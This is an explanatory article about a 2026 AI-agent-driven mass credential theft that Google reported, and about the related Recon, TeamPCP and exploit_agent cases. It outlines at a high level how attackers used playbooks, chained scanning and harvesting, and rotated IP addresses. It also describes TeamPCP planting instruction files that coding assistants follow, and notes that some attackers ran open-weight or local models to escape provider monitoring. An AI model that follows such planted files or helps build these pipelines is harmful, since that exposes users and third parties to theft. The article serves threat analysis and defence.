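# The 2026 AI-run credential theft that Google says took under six hours

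## What was the six-hour credential theft?

The credential theft was a mass theft of logins in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker who had broken into one organisation's cloud account gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions. The attacker used these to plan, build and run, in less than six hours, an operation that stole thousands of third parties' credentials. Google's investigators suspect the motive was money. Google published the case on 8 September 2026 in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. The French targets that news outlets reported in November were targets of a different operation, exploit_agent.

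The attacker used no new hacking technique. CyberInsider reported that researchers at Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the company's team for tracking attackers, found the attack significant because of how quickly and independently the AI combined existing ones. Most of the attack's components are things that legitimate companies use every day.

### Credentials, and why a key can beat a password

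A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system. Passwords are the most familiar kind. Programs also use credentials, such as API keys and access tokens. An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends to a service to show that it is allowed to use it. An access token does much the same job, often for a limited time or set of actions.

An attacker with a working credential can simply log in, and the visit looks like the real user's. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of attack techniques. Its entry *Valid Accounts* lists many groups that have logged in this way. The extortion group INC Ransom got into victims' systems through real accounts, and the criminal group Indrik Spider kept its access through a victim's own VPN, the private connection that lets staff work remotely. A companion entry, *Unsecured Credentials*, covers where attackers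 find credentials, which is often in ordinary places, such as passwords saved in email. Credential harvesting means collecting credentials in bulk for later use or sale.

A cloud key can be worth more than a password. A password normally opens one person's account, and many services also ask that person for a second proof, such as a code from a phone. Keys are for software, so there is usually nobody to provide a second proof. Keys can also stay valid for a long time. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes suspicious activity at a global healthcare organisation that came from a long-lived credential for the developers' automated build system. A key also carries whatever permissions its owner attached to it, which in a cloud account may include switching on new machines at the owner's expense.

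Another of Google's cases from the same period shows how much an attacker can do with a single credential. The attacker got into a victim's cloud through an exposed access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, without stealing another credential, the attacker then enabled the victim's AI services, set up tools for reaching the models, started new machines and applied for a larger allowance of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models.

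Attackers often use one stolen credential to get others. Mandiant investigated a break-in at a software provider where the attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant and collected GitHub tokens from it. The attacker then released a self-copying program into about 100 of the company's code repositories to gather the secrets stored there.

Mitchell reported that average underground prices for accounts with AI services and coding tools more than doubled during 2026. Thieves who used to copy the contents of web browsers have also begun taking coding assistants' settings files, because those files may hold API keys in plain text.

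### Working from someone else's cloud

A cloud account lets a customer rent a provider's computers and pay by use. The customer can start or stop machines within minutes, either by hand or with a program. An intruder with enough access can also start and stop machines, and the account holder pays for the use.

Attackers want a respectable company's cloud machines partly for money and partly for their IP addresses, the numbered addresses from which machines send internet traffic. Defenders routinely block addresses with a bad record, and these have none. SiliconANGLE reported in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) that traffic in the six-hour campaign came from the victim's own addresses and so looked legitimate. The attacker's system also used IP rotation, changing the address its traffic came from to make it harder to block or trace.

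Some attackers also want to avoid being monitored by AI companies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check customers' prompts for signs of abuse and close their accounts. GTIG suspects that a China-linked group it labels UNC6508 avoided this monitoring by installing an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, inside clouds it had broken into. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), an article in The Hacker News, explains that no AI company sees the prompts in such a setup. The attacker in the six-hour theft used a coding chatbot instead.

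### How a chatbot becomes an agent

A language model on its own produces only text. Someone who asks a basic chatbot for a program has to copy it, run it, and report the error message back to the chatbot if the program fails.

An AI agent is a model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes. The software sends each command's output back to the model, which uses it to write the next command, until the model reaches the goal or gets stuck. The February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) defined agentic AI as systems that can reason through complex tasks, make independent decisions and carry out many steps without constant human oversight.

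PROMPTSPY, Android malware that GTIG analysed in its May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), is a small example of the loop. It sends Google's Gemini model a description of what is on the phone's screen. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap at a certain spot, and the malware performs it.

Programmers use this loop to repair failing tests, and a scan that breaks down halfway is a similar problem, so a coding tool was useful for this theft. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the AI managed the scanning for weaknesses, fixed faults as they came up and handled the IP rotation without manual intervention. Mandiant describes the general change as the model becoming "a participant rather than an advisor".

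Google describes the attacker's system as a multi-agent framework, which is software that divides a job among several agents and coordinates them. The attacker used playbooks to define the job.

A playbook is a plain text file of instructions that an agent reads before and during its work. It can set out the goal, the order of the steps and what to do when a step fails. In the six-hour campaign, the attacker had playbooks ready in advance, in Markdown, a simple format of headings and lists that programmers use for notes. Developers write very similar files to tell a coding assistant how their project works.

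So a text file can do some of the work that once required a program or a trained person. GTIG saw attackers experiment with an add-on for a coding assistant that contained more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform had collected between 2010 and 2016. Given those cases, a model is more likely to read code as an experienced analyst would. Attackers can also exploit coding assistants' readiness to follow files to target the people who use them. A criminal group known as TeamPCP planted files in the hidden project folders that these assistants read, and some of the files led the assistants to run the group's scripts.

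### GTIG and Mandiant

Google has two teams behind the published account, and they learn about attacks in different ways.

Gizmodo describes GTIG as a research team within Google that monitors emerging cyberthreats. One of its sources is Gemini, because people who misuse the model leave traces with Google. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state group, TEMP.Zagros, that asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, and Google used what it learned to disrupt the campaign. GTIG also follows English- and Russian-language underground forums and does its own research into attackers' tools.

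Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, traced the six-hour campaign, SiliconANGLE reported. Mandiant investigates break-ins for the affected organisations using evidence from their systems, so its findings do not depend on whose AI the attacker used.

The two teams see a lot, but they have the closest view of attackers who use Gemini and victims who call in Mandiant. They could easily miss an attack that uses another company's model on an organisation that never notices. When GTIG calls something a "first", it is safest to read this as the first that Google has found.

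### Google's reports, from November 2025 to November 2026

GTIG described the six-hour campaign in one of the reports on attackers' use of AI that it has lately published every few months. Together, the reports show that attackers' use of AI has changed fairly quickly.

On 5 November 2025 GTIG described the first malware it had found that calls a language model while running. The Russian state group APT28 used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. Another, QUIETVAULT, stole credentials and then used AI tools already on the victim's machine to search for more.

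The report of 12 February 2026 mostly covered attempts to copy Gemini by sending it huge numbers of prompts, and HONESTCUE, malware that used Gemini to write part of its code. GTIG had seen no breakthrough by state-backed groups. It had found a tool advertised as offering autonomous agents, but no evidence of such capabilities in real attacks. The six-hour campaign took place within the next five months.

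On 11 May 2026 GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Criminals were planning a mass attack together, and among their exploits GTIG found a script for bypassing two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, often required after a password) in a popular open-source administration tool. GTIG worked with the tool's vendor to disclose the flaw, and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. To use the script, the attackers would still have needed valid logins.

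GTIG inferred that AI was involved mostly from the script's style. The script had many explanatory notes like those in tutorials, a made-up severity rating, and a neat, textbook layout. On this basis, GTIG had high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to weaponize it, though it did not think the model was Gemini.

The style is good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could discover a weakness and then ask a chatbot to write the code. GTIG also pointed to the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption about trust that a developer had written into the program. Conventional scanners look for crashes and badly handled input, so they tend to miss such mistakes. Language models are better at finding them because they can compare what the code does with what its author seems to have intended. This makes AI discovery plausible,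 but human reviewers catch such mistakes too. By September Mandiant was calling the episode "the first publicly confirmed case" of its kind, which is firmer than the "we believe" in GTIG's original report.

Other attackers were trying out agents by then. The May report also covers a suspected China-linked group that used two agentic tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group used the tools mainly to explore the targets and check for weaknesses.

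GTIG's report of 8 September 2026, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covered the six-hour campaign, thefts of companies' AI models, and TeamPCP's attacks on open-source software. Its main point was that attackers had begun to let models make decisions across several steps of an attack, which leaves defenders less time to react.

Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a post dated 30 October, came out before the next full report. It offered guidance on defending against intruders who use ARTEX and similar agentic frameworks. ARTEX is an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

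The latest report in the series, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (16 November 2026), said that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time", according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). The evidence for this came from exploit_agent.

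## How did the campaign run, step by step?

The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account and set up AI agents there. The agents scanned outside systems for weaknesses and collected credentials from them. As they worked, they fixed errors and changed the addresses their traffic came from. The outlets that covered Google's report give the order of these events but no times for the separate steps.

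### The foothold in the cloud

According to SiliconANGLE, the attacker "first broke into" the organisation's cloud infrastructure, gaining a foothold (the first working access to a victim's systems), and then assembled the AI system. EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) gives the same order.

The foothold gave the attacker a base for the rest of the operation. A hijacked cloud disguises attackers' traffic and saves them from building their own infrastructure, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026). Without a hijacked cloud, an attacker would typically have to rent servers under a false identity, set them up, and replace them whenever a provider closed the account.

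The AI may have played no part in the break-in. ITPro's article opens by saying the attackers used AI agents to compromise the cloud, but later says the attacker broke in and then deployed the agents. The second version fits the other accounts. The attacker could still have asked a chatbot for help with the break-in, but nobody has reported that.

### The chatbot, the prompt and the playbooks

Once inside, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, or playbooks, for the agents. ITPro calls the prompt "simple". It could probably be simple because the playbooks held the detail.

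A person running this job by hand would have kept the plan in their head or explained it to a team. A playbook gives agents the plan in a file. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long scan produces far more than that, so an agent may lose track of its original task. If the task is in the file, the agent can read it again. Agents that share a job also need to follow the same rules, and they can all read them in the same file instead of being briefed separately.

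Playbooks are also easy to reuse. An attacker who loses access to one cloud account can copy the files to another and start again, and can pass them to someone less skilled.

The attacker had the playbooks ready before the campaign started. The press accounts do not reproduce their text, and outlets disagree about the files' names. Techzine's article *Google* calls them AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md. But *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Markovic, 2026) and CyberInsider report that GTIG found files with those names elsewhere, on an exposed command-and-control server, a machine an attacker uses to direct tools and gather results. That server hosted Recon, a system for exploring targets and managing stolen credentials. CyberInsider says GTIG discovered it separately.

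Techzine may well have merged the two cases, which neither Markovic nor CyberInsider connects. Or both attackers may have used the same file names, since AGENTS.md is a common name for instructions to coding agents. The names have not been confirmed for the six-hour campaign, and readers who assume the files are the same may also attribute Recon's haul of more than 23,800 secrets to the campaign.

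### Building the system

The attacker used the chatbot, prompt and playbooks to build what CyberInsider describes as an automated pipeline for scanning and harvesting. A pipeline is a chain of programs in which each one passes its results to the next. This one had to start by finding weak systems and end by storing the credentials taken from them.

Most of the work in building a pipeline is connecting the tools. One tool's output rarely has the format that the next one requires, so a programmer writes code to convert it, runs the whole chain and fixes what breaks. This can take a skilled person days. It is routine work for a coding assistant, which can write, test and correct the connecting code within minutes. It is unclear from the accounts how much new code the AI wrote and how much it simply connected existing tools. CyberInsider describes the general trend as agents coordinating established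 tools.

Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* quotes GTIG as saying that automation with scripts "has long been a staple" of attackers' operations, but that newer AI systems can reason through complex tasks and make "dynamic decisions". A script follows preset steps, and if something unexpected happens, it usually stops or carries on wrongly until a person steps in. An agent can look at what happened and choose another step.

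Markovic also describes a less successful effort, in which a China-linked espionage group used Gemini to design a framework for testing targets' defences. The framework was supposed to observe a target, reason about what to do and act in unpredictable surroundings. The group got no further than trying to build it, and GTIG disabled the accounts and other assets behind the attempt. It's unclear whether the group would have succeeded if Google had left it alone. Its task was probably harder, since it wanted an agent that could find its way through an unfamiliar system, while the six-hour campaign seems to have repeated much the same procedure on many systems.

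### Scanning for weak systems

Vulnerability scanning means checking many systems for weaknesses an attacker could use. A scan usually begins with port scanning, which finds which of a machine's numbered entry points respond. In the next step, service parsing, the scanner reads the responses to work out which programs are running, and often which versions. It can then compare the results with lists of known flaws.

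Conventional scanners already do all this very quickly. The slower work around the scan falls to people, who have to choose the targets, set the pace of the scan, read the results, throw out false alarms and decide which findings to follow up. With thousands of systems, reading the results alone could take days.

An agent can take over much of this because scan results are text. Language models handle text in many formats well, and they can draw on a lot of information about common software and its flaws. GTIG says the AI managed the scanning pipeline, which probably means that ordinary scanning software checked the individual systems while the agents started the scans, read the results and decided what to do next. Having a language model examine every system itself would have been slow and expensive.

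### Collecting the credentials

The scan led straight into the theft. ITPro describes automated scanning and credential harvesting together, with thousands of third parties' credentials as the result.

The accounts give few details of how the agents got from a weak system to a stolen credential. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, called the operation "a mass exploitation campaign" in a statement to The Hacker News. That description suggests that the agents exploited weaknesses in many outside systems. It fits less well with emptying the host organisation's own password stores.

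Servers are good places to look for credentials because the programs on them need credentials to work. A shop's website, for example, needs a password for its customer database and an API key for its payment service, and developers often keep both in a settings file. If a weakness lets an outsider read that file, they can steal everything in it without tricking an employee.

To do this by hand, a thief would go through the material from each system, pick out anything that looked like a password or key, work out which service it belonged to and remove the duplicates. Simple programs can do some of this, since many API keys have a recognisable format. Passwords are harder to detect because they have no set format. A language model can use the surrounding text to judge whether a string is a real password or an example that a developer left in a template.

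Attackers usually steal credentials in bulk with an infostealer, malware that copies passwords and other secrets from an infected endpoint, such as a laptop. According to Markovic, GTIG describes a move from "passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting". In agentic harvesting, the attacker's software searches for servers that hold secrets, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for people to infect their own computers.

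GTIG made that remark about Recon, which also shows what can happen after credentials are collected. Soon after GTIG detected the server, its exposed folder became a working dashboard that sorted, checked and managed stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services, in real time. Nobody has reported a similar dashboard in the six-hour campaign or said whether the attacker tested the credentials.

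### Repairing errors

Long automated jobs often break. A program may be missing a component, a target may send back something unexpected, or a machine may run out of memory. When a conventional script fails, the operator has to notice, read the error message, find the cause and restart the job, which may not happen until morning if the operator is asleep.

During the six-hour campaign, the AI dealt with errors as they arose, much as a coding assistant repairs a failing test. An error message often gives a good hint about the cause. The AI may need several attempts at a fix, but each one takes little time.

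SiliconANGLE says the troubleshooting ran without an operator, which would have saved the attacker time. eSecurity Planet argues that the biggest change may be the shorter gap between successful steps, and this fits the campaign well. Scanners were already fast, so much of the time saved probably came from work that would otherwise have waited for a person.

### Changing addresses

A mass scan sends many requests, and a target that gets too many from one IP address may block that address. IP rotation spreads the requests over several addresses, so each sends fewer and the attacker can continue if some are blocked.

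Cloud accounts make it fairly easy to change IP addresses. Providers assign addresses to their customers' machines, and a customer can usually give one back and get another. A person could do this by hand each time a target blocked an address, but would have to watch the traffic constantly. A simple script could change addresses on a timer. An agent can also check failed requests, judge whether a block caused them, and switch only when necessary.

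It isn't clear how much judgement the agents used in rotating IP addresses, the job in the campaign that needed AI least. GTIG writes that the AI executed "IP rotation logic", which could mean that it followed rules somebody had already written.

The addresses also had no record of abuse, because they belonged to the victim's cloud. A target whose only defenses were limiting requests per address and blocking known bad addresses might have let the traffic through.

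CyberInsider says the legitimate addresses "potentially" made the traffic harder to tell from normal activity. Targets could still have recognised a scan by examining the requests themselves, and the host organisation could have noticed its own machines contacting large numbers of outside systems.

### What the six hours cover

ITPro and Markovic both say the attacker used the chatbot to plan, build and run the campaign in under six hours. The attacker had already broken into the cloud before those six hours began.

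Some shorter summaries make it less clear that the six hours began after the break-in. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, writes that attackers compromised a cloud resource, "then planned, built and executed" the campaign in less than six hours. A quick reader could count the break-in as part of the six hours, though the word "then" places it earlier. ITPro's first sentence is less careful and includes everything in the six hours, even the cloud compromise.

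The six hours probably ran from the start of planning to the end of the harvest, though sources describe the end point differently. eSecurity Planet says the attackers completed the campaign in that time, Hultquist speaks of criminals who "conducted" it in six hours, and ITPro and Markovic also include its execution. However, Techzine says the attacker launched the campaign in less than six hours, and CyberInsider says "build and launch". Taken literally, these two accounts would allow the harvesting to go on for longer.

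The figure therefore excludes the break-in, which could have taken minutes or weeks, and probably the writing of the playbooks, since the attacker had them ready. Any sale or use of the credentials came later.

The organisations that lost credentials had less than six hours to react, because part of that time went on planning and building the system the agents needed before they could scan anyone. The host organisation had longer, at least in principle, because the intruder was already in its cloud when the six hours began.

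### What is still unknown

The published accounts don't state how the attacker got the foothold, which cloud provider was involved, or how long the attacker had been inside before starting the campaign. These details would help other cloud customers close the same way in and avoid becoming the host of a similar campaign.

The chatbot is also unnamed. It wasn't necessarily Gemini, because Google Threat Intelligence Group's report covers the misuse of other companies' tools as well. More than one model may have been behind it. Markovic describes another China-linked group that used a tool called CC Switch to send requests to Claude, Gemini or Codex, which come from three different companies.

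If the model ran on its maker's servers, the maker may have records of the prompts, which could show whether the model refused any requests and how the attacker got around any refusals. It would also be useful to know who paid for the model's use. GTIG says the cost of good models and powerful computers is one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, and a stolen account would remove much of that cost.

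The accounts don't give the number of agents or explain how they divided the work. The origin of the playbooks is also unknown. The attacker could have written them, bought them or had a chatbot draft them.

The accounts also omit which weaknesses the agents looked for and how many systems they scanned. The weaknesses were probably already known. GTIG described no new hacking technique in the campaign, and CyberInsider reports that, as of September, GTIG had not seen attackers use AI to find and exploit zero-days from start to finish against real targets. If the weaknesses were known, some victims could perhaps have prevented the theft by installing an update or changing their settings.

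It is also unclear what ended the campaign. The agents may have finished their list of targets, the attacker may have stopped them, or the host organisation may have noticed and shut them out.

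## Who was robbed, who did it, and how good is the evidence?

The victims were the organisation whose cloud account the attacker took over and the third parties whose credentials the AI agents collected. Google has not named any of them and says only that "thousands" of credentials were stolen. It suspects that the attacker wanted money, but it has not linked the theft to any group or country. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Google. Its investigators seem to have had good access to the evidence, but outsiders can check very little of it.

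### The host organisation

EconoTimes notes that Google did not identify the organisation whose cloud the attacker used. The press accounts don't give its industry, size or country either.

The host may have suffered harm that had little to do with stolen passwords. It was probably liable for the machines the attacker ran. The host also looked like the attacker to the scan's targets, because the traffic came from its addresses. Security services could have blocklisted those addresses, which might have disrupted the host's ordinary business, and some targets may have complained to the host or its cloud provider. Nobody has reported whether the attacker also took the host's own data.

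### The stolen credentials

ITPro and CyberInsider both refer to thousands of "third-party credentials", meaning credentials that belonged to somebody other than the host. The number of victims could be much smaller than the number of credentials, because a single server may hold a dozen passwords and keys, and a single company may run many servers. At ten credentials per server, 3,000 credentials would come from only 300 servers.

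A better-documented theft gives some idea of what attackers can steal this way. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) examined a server that an attacker had left open to the internet while running another AI-assisted credential theft. The attacker's system appeared able to scan millions of targets, and its logs indicated more than 900 confirmed compromises. The stolen data included many settings files in which programs keep secrets, along with credentials for AI providers, cloud services, payment platforms, databases and messaging systems. The attacker was also sorting the data to find the most useful accounts.

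The six-hour campaign may have produced a similar mixture, but Google's published figure doesn't break the credentials down by type. The type matters to the victims because a thief with a database password may be able to copy customers' records, while a payment key could allow fraud. Keys for AI services can also be resold. Techzine reports that sellers in one large operation offered stolen AI access at 40 to 60 percent below retail price, and that the security company Sysdig puts the cost to victims at more than $100,000 a day in some cases.

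IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) refers to thousands of "logins" in its headline. These may have been people's email passwords, but a scan of servers is at least as likely to turn up keys that belong to organisations and that nobody types in.

Google also hasn't said what happened to the credentials afterwards, according to EconoTimes. The accounts don't mention whether anyone warned the owners, who could make a stolen key useless by replacing it.

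Later misuse would be hard to trace, because a company that suffers a break-in months afterwards may never learn where the intruder got the key. Crime statistics are little help. EconoTimes cites FBI figures of about $20.9 billion in reported internet crime losses for 2025, but these end before the campaign began and don't separate out credential theft.

### What Google says about the attacker

Mandiant traced the campaign to a "suspected financially motivated actor", in SiliconANGLE's wording. EconoTimes also kept the word "suspected", but CyberInsider, ITPro, Techzine and The Hacker News dropped it and so presented the financial motive as fact.

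The coverage does not include Google's reasons for suspecting a financial motive, but the pattern of the theft fits one. Someone who takes thousands of credentials from many unrelated systems probably means to sell them or search them for something profitable. Spies more often start with particular targets, though they also collect credentials in bulk. A ransom demand or an advertisement for the stolen keys would be stronger evidence, but nobody has reported either.

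Mandiant presumably had some reason for labeling the attacker financially motivated, and didn't just apply the label by default. It classed financially motivated groups as 41% of the threat clusters (sets of activity that investigators attribute to the same attacker) it observed in 2025, down from 55% in 2024, so a default guess of "money" would often be wrong.

It's also unclear how many people took part. The Hacker News calls the attacker a "hacking group", Techzine a "hacker collective", and GTIG's Hultquist refers to "criminals". But most of the accounts use "actor", which in security jargon can mean one person or a group. ITPro says the AI framework let the attacker work at a scale and speed usually associated with larger groups, so the size of the theft is weak evidence of how many people were involved.

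Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) makes a similar point about attacks that the company investigated itself. A hacktivist, several financially motivated individuals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against multiple victims, which Anthropic says would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic also says that investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a reliable sign of a well-funded group. So one person could plausibly have run the six-hour campaign, though these cases are no evidence that one person did.

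Google often gives an attacker a label beginning with UNC, for "uncategorized", when it has grouped some activity together but can't match it to a known group. The label lets later reports link new attacks to old ones. The accounts of the six-hour campaign don't mention one, so readers will find it hard to tell if the same attacker turns up again. The Russian-speaking operators and French websites in some November articles belong to exploit_agent.

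### Recon and TeamPCP

Two other credential thefts in Google's September report are easy to confuse with this one because they also involve AI and large numbers of secrets.

The first is Recon, the system on the exposed server, which collected more than 23,800 secrets. This seems to be a separate theft, because a writer who knew that the six-hour campaign had taken 23,800 credentials would probably not have called them "thousands".

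Recon's files also show how it works in more detail than anyone has published for the six-hour campaign. Besides the two instruction files with disputed names, the server held a file on using agents for vulnerability research, a "memory" folder, and a folder apparently named after OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. A memory folder would let agents keep notes between sessions, which suggests that the operator meant the system to run for a long time. The tools GTIG found could in principle be a later version of the six-hour attacker's own, but no account makes that connection.

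It is also unclear which theft GTIG's remark about "offensive agentic harvesting" refers to. Markovic's article applies it to Recon, which is probably right. But Mitchell, at the end of an article about the whole report, quotes GTIG as saying only "this operation", and the remark would describe the six-hour campaign just as well.

TeamPCP, which Google also calls UNC6780, is easier to separate. The group tampers with software that programmers install. In March 2026 it poisoned LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models, and it has since compromised software on a large scale across the public libraries PyPI, npm and Docker Hub. Developers who install a poisoned package also install a credential stealer. GTIG told The Hacker News that the group used one stealer, SANDCLOCK, in March and April and its successor, DUSTMAKER, from April onwards. The group sells what it steals or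 works with extortion gangs.

TeamPCP and the six-hour attacker were active in the same quarter, and both stole for money. But TeamPCP's thefts went on for months and depended on developers installing malicious software, while the six-hour attacker scanned for weak systems. Hultquist also treats them as different. He told SiliconANGLE that groups such as TeamPCP are a newer category that targets AI systems as companies install them.

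### What Mandiant could have seen

The best reason to believe the account is that Mandiant investigated the case, and a hijacked cloud account often holds a lot of evidence. Cloud providers usually record which user started a machine and when. Instruction files may still be on the disk, and coding assistants often save their session histories. These records could show the attacker's tools and the time between the first instruction and the last theft. The coverage doesn't specify which records Mandiant had, but the playbooks and the six-hour figure are the sort of details that would come from them.

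The number of stolen credentials is probably less certain. If the agents saved their results in the host's cloud, Mandiant could have counted the entries, but some might have been duplicates, expired keys or examples from a manual. To know how many worked, somebody would have had to test them or ask their owners. The motive is even less certain, because logs of a theft may not show why the thief did it.

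### What outsiders can't check

Google has not published the logs or named a victim who could confirm the story, so readers have to trust its investigators. Google also has a commercial interest, because alarming accounts of fast, AI-driven attacks are good advertising for its threat-intelligence product. The page where Google Threat Intelligence Group published the September report invites readers to get a demonstration of that product.

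But Google also sells AI models and cloud services, and reading about attackers who use them may put customers off both. The report describes an espionage group's misuse of Google's own Gemini, and GTIG said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. A company trying only to frighten customers would have left that out. Google's commercial interest is a better reason to be wary of the report's emphasis and wording than to suspect that Google invented the break-in.

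Incident responders also have ordinary reasons for withholding details. Their clients usually expect confidentiality, and companies would be slower to call for help if they expected publicity. A named victim may face lawsuits and questions from regulators. Publishing the attacker's files could help imitators, and revealing too much about the evidence could show the attacker what to delete next time. In this case, some of the stolen credentials may still work, so a list of affected companies would be useful to other thieves.

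These reasons justify withholding the names, the playbooks and the raw logs, but they are less convincing for the rest. Google could probably have given a rounded count, a list of credential types or the number of affected organisations without exposing anybody. SiliconANGLE says Google gave similar information elsewhere in the same report, describing the victims of several extortion cases as technology, healthcare and media companies in North America and Europe. Google may not have had comparable information about the six-hour campaign's victims, or it may have chosen not to share it.

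Investigators can sometimes publish much more, as The DFIR Report did in its case. Its analysts worked from a server the attacker had exposed, and they could describe the logs, the number of compromises and the kinds of data. Readers still have to trust the analysts, but they have more specific claims to test. Critics similarly complained about missing technical evidence when Anthropic reported an AI-run espionage campaign in 2025.

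### Whether anyone else has confirmed it

The evidence is narrower than the number of articles about the theft suggests. The September coverage draws on Google's report and statements from the company. EconoTimes published its account on 16 October, more than five weeks after the report, and relies on the same document. The IBTimes UK headline of 17 November says that Google "confirms" the attack, which implies that Google was backing up someone else's claim, but Google was the original source.

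ITPro quoted an outsider, Ronald Lewis of the software security company Black Duck, who said that risks were developing faster than many organisations could measure and govern them. His comment is about the trend and neither supports nor challenges Google's account of this theft. The cases from Anthropic and The DFIR Report are more useful. They concern different attacks, but they make the six-hour campaign easier to believe because they show that other investigators have seen people use AI against many victims.

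The OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* is weak confirmation of the events. It is an entry in a public database of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries. The entry classes the events as an "incident", meaning that the use of AI led to actual harm. But the reasoning for that label refers to a press article, and both the reasoning and the summary are marked "AI generated". The page also warns readers not to treat its contents as the OECD's official views. The summary mixes credential theft, supply-chain attacks and extortion together, so it is a poor source for working out which attack did what.

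Better confirmation could come from a public statement by the host organisation, or from the chatbot's maker publishing what it saw of the attacker's session. Some of the scanned organisations may also have kept records showing when the traffic arrived and what the sender was looking for, but they could connect those records with this campaign only if they knew which addresses the attacker used.

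## Were French organisations among the victims?

No published account places a French organisation among the victims of the six-hour campaign. Google hasn't said which countries the victims were in, and neither have the outlets that covered its September report. The French websites mentioned in many November articles were targets of exploit_agent, a separate AI attack system that Google described on 16 November 2026.

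Some of the credentials stolen in the six-hour campaign could belong to French organisations, because the attacker scanned outside systems in bulk and could have reached servers in France. The same is true of any country with many servers, so the scanning is no particular reason to suspect that France was affected.

### How exploit_agent works

Bayard (2026), in *Google a découvert des agents IA pirates à l'assaut de plusieurs sites*, reports that Google's investigation began when its researchers found the attack tool on a server the hackers had mistakenly left open to the internet. Google found Recon, the credential-theft system in its September report, on an exposed server too, so the two are also easy to confuse.

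The tool exploits the delay between the release of a security fix, or patch, and its installation. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone with the old and new versions can compare them to get a good idea of where the flaw was. Every website running the old version still has the flaw.

Attackers have studied patches this way for many years, but it used to take a specialist to pick out the security fixes from an update's many unrelated changes, work out the flaw and write a program to exploit it. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes how exploit_agent gives this work to several AI agents, which continuously compare versions of widely used software. When a fix appears, they infer the flaw, draft an exploit and run it. This is the basis for Google's claim that the attack was the first without a human in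 the loop.

The agents use both frontier models (the most capable available) and models that run on the operators' own machines. The accounts don't name the models or explain why the agents use both kinds. The operators may have used local models for requests that a commercial provider would have refused or reported.

The programs that exploit_agent examined included Spectra, an add-on for WordPress, the world's most widely used software for building websites. *Un seuil important a été dépassé* (Leclerc, 2026) reports that Google published a screenshot of the tool going through Spectra's code. A popular add-on suits this method because it runs on many sites, and some of their owners will be late to update. But *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (Lazzaroni, 2026) points out that the analysis of Spectra doesn't prove that the add-on had an exploitable flaw. The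 screenshot is therefore better evidence of what interested the operators than of how they got into any particular site.

GTIG's Hultquist told reporters that attackers who use such tools can work quickly and on a large scale without any zero-days. He said that working backwards from a patch is much easier than looking for a flaw that nobody knows about. The operators could leave the hardest part of the research, finding the flaw, to the software's makers.

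According to Bayard, Google found that some of the AI-generated attack programs failed. Otto gives a related example from PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Otto doesn't connect these with exploit_agent, but they show that a model can turn a fix into a plausible exploit that doesn't work.

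The server also held scripts for the later stages of a break-in. Some explored a victim's internal network or guessed passwords. Others installed web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a website remotely, and one deleted web shells left by rival attackers. The operators evidently expected to reach sites that others had already broken into. This fits criminals who look for neglected websites somewhat better than spies with a short list of targets.

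### The evidence about French websites

Google's evidence for the French targets comes from data on the same server. Otto reports that victim data there suggested French media, entertainment and education websites were targeted. Bayard describes the data as stolen from victims and quotes Google's report, in French, as saying that the operators were particularly interested in these sites.

Some French sites were probably among the victims. The presence of victims' data suggests that some of the break-ins succeeded, and this data was what led Google to France. But a site could have been targeted without being breached, and Lazzaroni notes that Google doesn't name the organisations or confirm that all of them were compromised. The accounts also don't give the number of sites or describe what the attackers took.

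Some of the coverage is more definite than this. The line under Leclerc's headline describes an AI hacking French sites by itself, while the article's text describes the tool as "targeting" them. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* also carries a headline about hackers "targeting France", which could suggest an attack on the French state, but the article mentions only websites connected with media, education and entertainment. The summary in *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l’IA trouver et exploiter* (Loupia, 2026) is closer to the evidence, describing the hackers as mainly interested in French media and education sites.

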